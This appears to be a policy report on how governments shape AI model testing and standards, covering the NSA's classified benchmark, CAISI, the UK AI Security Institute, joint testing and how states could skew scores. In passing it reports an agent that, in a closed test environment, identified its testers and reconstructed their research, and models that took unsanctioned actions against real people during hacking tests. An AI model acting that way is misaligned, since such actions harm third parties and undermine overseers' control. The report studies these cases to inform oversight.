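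The framework for giving the government access to models is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can provide access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. In the order, this period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. Some press reports instead describe it as 30 days before public release.

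Developers and the government choose those partners together. The purpose is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure use a powerful model to strengthen their security before attackers have it. This is sensible, but it gives the government a say in which companies can repair their systems first, and the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

Section 3 has no provision for developers to opt out of having their models tested or labelled, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. In practice, the NSA needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but once the model is on sale, the agency can use it like any other customer. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order gives developers no right to appeal a label, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

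The last part of section 3 rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models, but it does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A developer may legally decline to take part in the framework, but it has reason to worry about what the government might do if it declines.

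Some accounts overstate the NSA's formal role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a consortium led by the NSA, although the order lists the Treasury first and names no leader. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments, but the order leaves that decision to the three departments jointly.

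### The NSA as tester and customer

The main objection to this arrangement is that the NSA helps to set the threshold, has the final say on it and has its own uses for the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". According to DiMolfetta, the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had also directed the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

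These uses give the NSA an interest in where the threshold is set. A lower threshold would bring more models into the programme, giving the agency early access to them. The agency could also gain from delaying a model that would help software companies find and repair flaws the NSA was exploiting. Neither motive shows that the NSA has misused its position, but a tester without them would be easier to trust.

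There are some checks. Two other departments share in building the benchmark, the director must consult others, and developers can withhold unreleased models. But everyone involved in the decision works for the same president. Hickok also notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

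The closest precedent is NIST's reliance on the NSA to review Dual EC. Outsiders could examine that algorithm because NIST had published it, but they have no comparable way to examine the AI benchmark. Some legislators would give independent assessors a role in testing, but the order does not.

### How much of the programme is running

The administration presented the framework to companies on 4 August, a day after declaring it final. The order had told the agencies to design it with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day's meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described what the companies reviewed as a draft, so it may not have been final.

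Testing began before the framework was in place. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given the government a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations like these.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that by mid-August the administration still had not identified the models likely to be covered or given a starting date. Kosiba spoke of many conversations with developers but did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. The White House had also told companies that the programme would exempt *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, although the order contains no such exemption. Testing before release would be especially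 useful for these models because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

Protect Democracy, the group behind the lawsuit that Hale reported, soon obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was surprised by how quickly the government responded, but wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Hickok had warned that the public could not use freedom of information requests to learn about the benchmark or its results. The lawsuit shows that such requests can still produce some records, although the government can lawfully withhold classified material.

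The most recent account suggests that the NSA is doing more than the framework describes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the US centre, in conversations that began in the summer, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

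If that is accurate, the NSA has been acting as a gatekeeper, a role section 3 gives it no authority to play. The companies may have agreed voluntarily, and there appears to be no public list of the models involved. Discretion was also defensible while users had not yet switched to newer encryption. Even so, this comes closer to covert influence than anything else known about the American programme, because for months the public did not know that the agency was influencing which models companies released. There is no public evidence that it falsified a test result.

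### The halt on publishing

*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the instruction to stop publishing on 9 June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the newspaper's report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the new order. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some in the administration objected that the order gave another group work the centre was already doing. The centre could still test models and share its findings within government.

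This was political control of a testing body, and it was only partly open. The officials held public positions, and members of Congress could challenge them once they knew about the instruction. But the administration never announced the instruction, and the public learned of it from unnamed sources.

Two assessments of Chinese models appeared in July anyway. The centre finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. It also disclosed that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but about six months behind the best American models in overall ability.

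The assessment includes American models only for comparison. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. For these tests, developers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
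| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The other July publication covered a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, run jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

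As of early December, the centre does not appear to have published an assessment of any US model since the June instruction, and NIST lists none in its recent AI news. The halt does not fully explain this. Before June, the public had seen only a small part of the centre's 40 or more evaluations, and the two that Budd cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers' reports do not make up for the missing assessments either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute but none by the American one.

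Because the centre publishes only on Chinese models, the public gets detailed government findings about their weaknesses but very little about the weaknesses of the American models that more Americans use. There is an innocent explanation for this. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so testing it requires no confidential access, whereas American developers share unreleased models under agreements that may restrict what the centre can disclose.

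Politicians from both parties objected to the halt. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it to work with the centre, but asked both men to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid unsafe models.

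Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised a narrower problem in August, citing reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI plan had directed the centre to research this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint because it has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards, but none on censorship. In his letter, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt, the deleted web page and the changes of director.

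### Two lost directors and a new chain of command

The centre lost two directors between April and July. Commerce first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. A department official then said Commerce had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since Commerce gave no reason.

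His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Commerce said it had always intended the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced out both men, but the evidence is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

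In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Cairncross had helped stop the centre's publications. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, with the job of coordinating the government's AI policy.

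An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed part of this. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and its annual allocation was $10 million, the same as its initial budget. The centre has mostly stopped publishing test results, but it still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The report's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

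Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The second view has some merit, because even an independent testing body does little to protect the public if nobody listens to it. Transformer reported that the centre had tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but that its results seemed to have little effect on the decision.

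But an informal chain of command makes it harder to find out who changed a report or kept it from publication. The centre's duties are not set by statute, so an administration can reorganise it without asking Congress. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write those duties into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. The bill would not stop political interference, but it would give Congress and the courts a legal mandate to judge that interference against. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, and what is known about the move amounts to political control, not sabotage.

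### How much needs to be secret

There is a serious case for a classified benchmark. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the benchmark leaked, it would no longer work as a hidden test set, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could train a model to fail it. The NSA also has experience of real hacking operations that the civilian centre is unlikely to match on its present budget.

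The critics object mainly to how much else is secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, wrote that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Hickok argues that smaller companies and researchers cannot tell where the threshold is, how it was set or whether the government treats developers alike. She also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, which is reasonable after Dual EC.

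Keeping the benchmark secret creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. A foreign intelligence service that stole the benchmark would learn what the government can detect, while American companies and researchers still could not see the benchmark.

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that a government can keep test questions secret and still publish useful results. PortBench is private, but the centre described what it measures, how it scores answers and how each model did, with margins of error. The classified benchmark may need more protection than a test of how well models rewrite software. That would justify withholding the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, but not how many models the NSA has assessed, whether it has asked a company to hold one back,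 or which companies received early access.

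## State influence on AI testing and standards outside the US

The UK AI Security Institute has published results on American models, including an assessment of how well Claude Mythos Preview can hack. The US centre does not appear to have published an assessment of an American model since June. The British institute has no legal right to test models, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to withhold new models from it. Governments also compete over international AI standards, and both the United States and China say openly that they want more influence over them.

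### A testing body inside the Cabinet Office

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside a ministry, which until July 2026 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to a government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. He also set up an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy and pursue AI's benefits for growth.

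The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser. The arrangement brings the institute's findings close to people who can act on them, but it also means that one of the institute's leaders advises on a strategy that the institute's test results could discredit.

No statute sets out the duties or powers of the UK's AI Security Institute. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked whether the government planned to grant the institute statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and did not commit to granting them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal right to model access among ten gaps in British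 AI safety policy. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The institute is much better funded than its American counterpart. Before the move, the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year and said it had more than 100 technical staff. ABC News reported that the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British figure. Its larger budget lets the British institute develop its own tests and hire people who could work at the companies it examines, so it depends less on an intelligence agency for expertise than NIST did when it had four cryptographers.

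### Links with GCHQ

In Britain, as in the United States, one agency handles both codebreaking and cyber defence. Britain's agency, GCHQ, includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and industry on security. The UK's AI Security Institute works with the NCSC and has had a GCHQ official as its head.

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* (2025) reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, had become interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute, and predicted closer partnerships with the intelligence agencies. The institute confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it, though it later named Beaumont's old job on its website. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology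 founder who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute.

The institute has also said that its advisory board includes national-security figures and that some of its policy and operations staff come from the national-security community. There appears to be no public count of how many people GCHQ has lent it.

Officials have described some of the joint work. In February 2025 a minister told Parliament in a letter that the institute was working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess the military and civilian uses of AI's scientific abilities, and drawing on the NCSC's expertise (DSIT, *Letter AI Security Institute*). The AI Security Institute has since shared work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced models. In October 2026 the two bodies began planning how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the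 Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Most of this looks like legitimate expert advice, because the government has acknowledged the relationship and hacking tests need people who understand real attacks. GCHQ has no publicly known power over the institute's results comparable to the NSA director's power over the American threshold under Executive Order 14409. But GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA, and an interim director who came from GCHQ and returned to it was badly placed to reassure outsiders about that conflict. No public evidence suggests that he changed a result.

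### What the institute can withhold

The AI Safety Institute's publication policy gives it a lot of discretion. The institute said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to limits on commercial, sensitive or national-security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, never certifies a model as safe.

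There are good reasons for these limits. Hidden test sets have to stay secret, and a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen would be dangerous. But readers cannot tell why a result is missing, so a minister who wanted to hide an awkward finding could leave it out without anyone falsifying a score.

Models can find out about tests even when the methods are confidential. In April 2026 the institute reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

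Ministers rely on the institute's numbers, so a distorted figure could affect policy quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a figure from the institute's tests. At that rate, models would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing 16-hour tasks in 20 months.

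### Who checks the institute

Parliament can question the institute but has had some trouble getting it to appear. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a request to meet, made almost two months earlier, was confirmed only that week, and that the institute then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. The institute's representatives gave evidence on 13 October, alongside officials and after a panel from the AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). MPs can press witnesses about policy and access, but they cannot check a score because they lack the confidential test data.

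Freedom of information law is a weak check on GCHQ's part in the work. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Cabinet Office, and therefore the institute, but section 23 exempts any information that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. Officials do not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. In the United States, Bernstein's lawsuit forced NIST to release records that showed how many NSA employees had worked with its post-quantum team. A British researcher who asked the institute how many GCHQ employees had worked with it would probably get no answer.

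The best evidence of the institute's independence is that it has published bad news about itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute changed its procedures as a result.

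On 29 November the AI Security Institute also wrote to warn Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, reproduces the session at which Burnham read parts of the letter aloud. His office published the letter the same afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). This is encouraging, but a finding that undercut government policy would be a harder test, because Burnham chose to publish this warning and it supported the international talks on AI safety that he was planning for Britain's G20 presidency.

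### American control over British access

Because access is voluntary, a foreign government can influence the institute's work without interfering in a test. In early September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not establish why. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

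Later that month, a political reason emerged for withholding a further set of models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to provide a model for the second time in a month. On 12 October the British AI minister said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office did not say what the Americans had asked for or what Britain had agreed to.

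This was political control, and the public learned of it mainly through the press. The delay apparently lasted weeks, and nobody has shown that it altered a result. But if American agencies always test models first, they can ask a company to change a model before British testers see it, or learn about a flaw before British testers can warn anyone. The institute published more than the US centre in 2026, but for the most advanced American models it could do so only as long as the US government did not object.

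### The international network's joint tests

If several countries tested the same model independently, a state that distorted one result would risk being exposed by the others. The obvious place to do this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began under another name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has run three joint exercises, but it designed them to improve testing methods, not to check members' results against each other.

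The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, using Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Members documented their methods and ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They then debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. The network published lessons about the testing process rather than concentrating on the scores.

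*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led. The full exercise covered two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the language model that marked the answers, measured against human reviewers' marks. These differences between languages do not show whether two national institutes would give the same model the same score.

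The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. The AI Security Institute lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants again focused on testing methods, because agents are hard to test consistently.

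The network does not appear to have published a comparison of national institutes' scores for the same model, so nobody knows how much two honest institutes would normally differ. Suppose one institute reports that a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 55 per cent. The gap could come from a different prompt, a version of the model that is cheaper to run, or deliberate under-testing, and the joint exercises do not show which is more likely. Members who debug code together and discuss early results are also less independent than members who test separately and submit their results before seeing anyone else's.

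The network does not seem to have a public rule on whether a member can attach a dissent to a joint result. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of an earlier meeting, reports where members agreed and which questions they left open. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* does the same for the Seoul meeting, which accompanied the network's best-practice guide. Readers can therefore see that a question is unsettled, but not necessarily which country disagreed. A member could presumably publish its own findings, as Britain and the United States did jointly on Kimi K3, but it might lose the other members' cooperation if it did so against their wishes.

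### Who writes AI standards

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee follows ISO's usual process, in which experts draft standards and countries vote on them. A full draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions don't count, so if 20 countries vote yes, eight vote no and 12 abstain, the draft has 71 per cent support but fails because 29 per cent of the votes are against it.

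American and Chinese interests have both been involved in the committee from the start. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, its first meeting was in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair was then a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei. Its best-known publication is ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard published in December 2023 that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

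European AI standards will carry more legal weight. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has a Danish secretariat and works in five steps:

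1. Experts from the national bodies write a draft, and consultants working for the Commission check it against the law.
2. The national bodies gather public comments and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more.
3. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies usually vote again.
4. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. Once it has done so, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

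A company can prove compliance in another way, but following the standard is usually cheaper. Someone who weakened a requirement in the draft could therefore weaken the law in practice without amending the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Such a majority is normal in standards work, since companies employ most of the experts and can afford to send them to meetings for years.

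The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out only that October. JTC 21 wrote this draft from scratch partly because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided that month to let drafts skip the second vote if the first went well, and to have a small group finish the six most delayed texts. They were aiming for the end of 2026. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, some of them to December 2027, largely because the standards were not ready. The shortcuts were public and understandable, but skipping a vote removes a chance to catch a late change, and a few people writing under time pressure are easier to influence than a full committee. Delay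 had a similar effect on X9, which struggled for so long to finish its random-number standard that it was willing to accept text from whoever would do the work.

### Open campaigns for influence

China's most controversial proposals went to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which governments and companies take part. In December 2019, the *Financial Times* cited leaked documents showing that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the firms proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human-rights groups objected that the drafts went beyond technical matters into how authorities should use the equipment. ITU standards are voluntary, but many developing countries adopt them because they lack the means to write their own.

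The proposals were openly Chinese, and ZTE and China Telecom had state shareholders, so this was political and commercial lobbying rather than sabotage. It is harder to tell how much the Chinese government directs such companies' votes. In 2018 Lenovo's founder had to defend the company against accusations of disloyalty because it had once voted against a technique that Huawei supported in 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards group. The accusations suggest that Chinese firms were under strong pressure to back a national champion, although Lenovo's vote shows that they did not always vote together.

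The United States is equally open about seeking what NIST calls "dominance". The White House's July 2025 AI plan complained that Chinese companies had influenced international bodies on facial recognition, and told American officials to promote American values in those bodies. Foreign delegates can allow for a declared bias like this, but the danger comes when a delegate presents a national advantage as a neutral technical choice, as happened with Dual EC.

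The EU responded with Regulation 2022/2480, which took effect in July 2023 and limits who may make decisions about standards that the Commission requests. Only representatives of national standards bodies may accept or refuse such a request, approve the new projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The regulation was aimed mainly at ETSI, where companies are members and can hold more votes than a country's standards body. The Commission had complained in 2022 that this gave some multinationals too much power.

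The rule makes it harder for a foreign state to gain control through a company's votes, but it does not stop foreign companies' European subsidiaries from sending experts to write the drafts. States can also put pressure on national bodies. The regulation would not have prevented governments from influencing ETSI's weak ciphers, which they did mainly through export licences and advice to the designers, long before anyone voted.

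Research on whether state-backed participation changes outcomes is thin and mostly limited to counts of proposals, leadership posts and votes. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) found that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily worked together on technical AI standards, but their governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards. Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise argued in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) that American politicians misread how China gains influence in standards bodies.

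States have had mixed results in shaping international standards. Some Chinese surveillance proposals became ITU standards, but it is unclear whether they changed what anybody bought or built. Huawei's "New IP", a plan for a redesigned internet that critics thought would help governments control traffic, failed to win agreement at the ITU in 2020 after American and European opposition. ISO's experts also rejected the NSA's two ciphers. The best-documented success is still an American one, ISO's adoption of Dual EC. Open campaigns seem to provoke organised resistance, but Dual EC met little because few people knew that the NSA had designed it.

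### China's AI safety body

China does not belong to the international network. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that Chinese institutions introduced in Paris in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been one of its leading figures.

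*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that the China AI Safety and Development Association served mainly to represent China in international discussions. Some members test models themselves, but in 2025 the association had no central testing team like Britain's. Its close and fairly visible ties to the state make it a useful contact for foreign governments but a poor source of independent findings about Chinese models.

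The Chinese state exerts more direct control through compulsory checks. Companies must assess chatbots and register them with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and listed content that violates "core socialist values" among the risks to cover. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so developers could not pass by making a model refuse everything.

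This is open political control of an AI evaluation. Foreign readers can see that a high score partly measures obedience to the Communist Party's limits on speech, and can discount it. But the questions officials ask in their own checks are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator treats companies alike or also tests for things it has not announced.

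## How a state could covertly distort an AI evaluation

China's regulator openly requires chatbots to refuse certain questions, so foreign readers can allow for that when they see a score. They couldn't do the same for a covertly distorted score, because it would look like an ordinary technical result. There is no documented case, so any account of how a state might do this is an inference from how evaluations run, the history of cryptography and institutes' published results.

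### Three motives

A state may want an evaluation to pass a model that it uses or that a favoured company sells. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the US government of making companies compete for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how their technology could be used. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so this is one side's account. But a government that did behave this way would have a reason to pass one company's model quickly and find fault with another's.

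A state may also want to condemn a rival's model. The US government openly tells its testing centre to look at Chinese models, and NIST presented the centre's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a response to that instruction. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, including private tests the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies. Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He offered this as his opinion, and an open instruction to study a competitor does not show that anyone rigged the results. The centre has also published findings that favour DeepSeek, reporting in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

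The third motive is to keep a flaw secret and use it before anyone fixes it. A test of an AI's hacking ability can uncover weaknesses in real software, and a test of its safeguards can uncover a way around them. This is probably the most realistic of the three motives for an intelligence agency, which already keeps some software flaws secret under the "nobody but us" approach. The agency would only have to leave the discovery out of the report, without changing a score, although disclosure rules might limit this.

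### The choice of tasks

An evaluator can change a model's score without touching any of its answers. Suppose a government tests a model's hacking ability with two kinds of task. Some involve websites, and others involve *binary code*, which is software in the form a computer runs, without the readable text its programmers wrote. The model solves 80 per cent of the web tasks and 20 per cent of the binary-code tasks. Its overall score depends on the mix:

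half web, half binary code: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent

30 per cent web, 70 per cent binary code: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 per cent

If the government takes extra precautions with any model that scores 45 per cent or more, only the first mix of tasks triggers them, even though the model's abilities are the same in both cases. The model's expected score would fall below the threshold on any test in which fewer than about 42 per cent of the tasks are web tasks.

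Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 200 tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical random error in a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 points for either mix. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points, and the gap is 12 points. Chance could still determine the result of a single test, since the model would score below 45 per cent on the equal mix about one time in 30.

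Outsiders who see only "38 per cent on 200 hacking tasks" cannot tell that another reasonable mix would have given 50 per cent. There are good arguments for both mixes, because websites are exposed to anyone on the internet, while much commercial software reaches users only as binary code. The staff who chose the tasks could notice a suspicious change, and so could the developer if it saw separate scores for each kind of task. The mix can also favour one company over another, since a competing model with the opposite strengths would score 50 per cent on the equal mix and 62 per cent on the other.

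Real models are often this uneven. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, the US centre CAISI recorded scores of 98.6 per cent on a mathematics test and 41.7 per cent on PortBench, its private software test.

The May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used its own set of tests and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The press treated the second result as a judgment of China's AI as a whole, as in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

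Even the way an evaluator combines the same scores affects the result. The centre used nine tests in five subject areas. In a simple average of all nine, Claude Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 5 points. If each subject counts equally, the lead grows to about 8, because the three mathematics tests, on which DeepSeek did slightly better, count for less. The centre's statistical method is more sophisticated than either average, but it also weights the subjects equally.

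The centre said it had committed to its tests in advance rather than picking them by their results. Its 2025 DeepSeek report provides some support for this, since it described at least five of the nine tests. Outsiders still cannot examine the tasks in PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent.

An evaluator also decides which qualities to measure. When the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, NIST published a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Readers can see the political interest behind that measure, but they would find it much harder to spot a political reason for leaving a measure out.

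### The threshold and the effort put into testing

A state could change the result of an evaluation by moving the threshold instead of altering the test. This is easier when officials set the threshold after seeing the model's score. For example, if a model has to score below the threshold to pass and officials know it scored 50 per cent, they can clear it by setting the threshold at 55 per cent or fail it by setting the threshold at 45.

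Few people could notice a distortion if the threshold is classified. Hickok points out that even a model's own developers may not learn its score if they lack security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside experts could catch a mistake by the NSA's director. This lack of outside scrutiny would be a problem even if everyone involved were honest, and it would make deliberate interference harder to detect.

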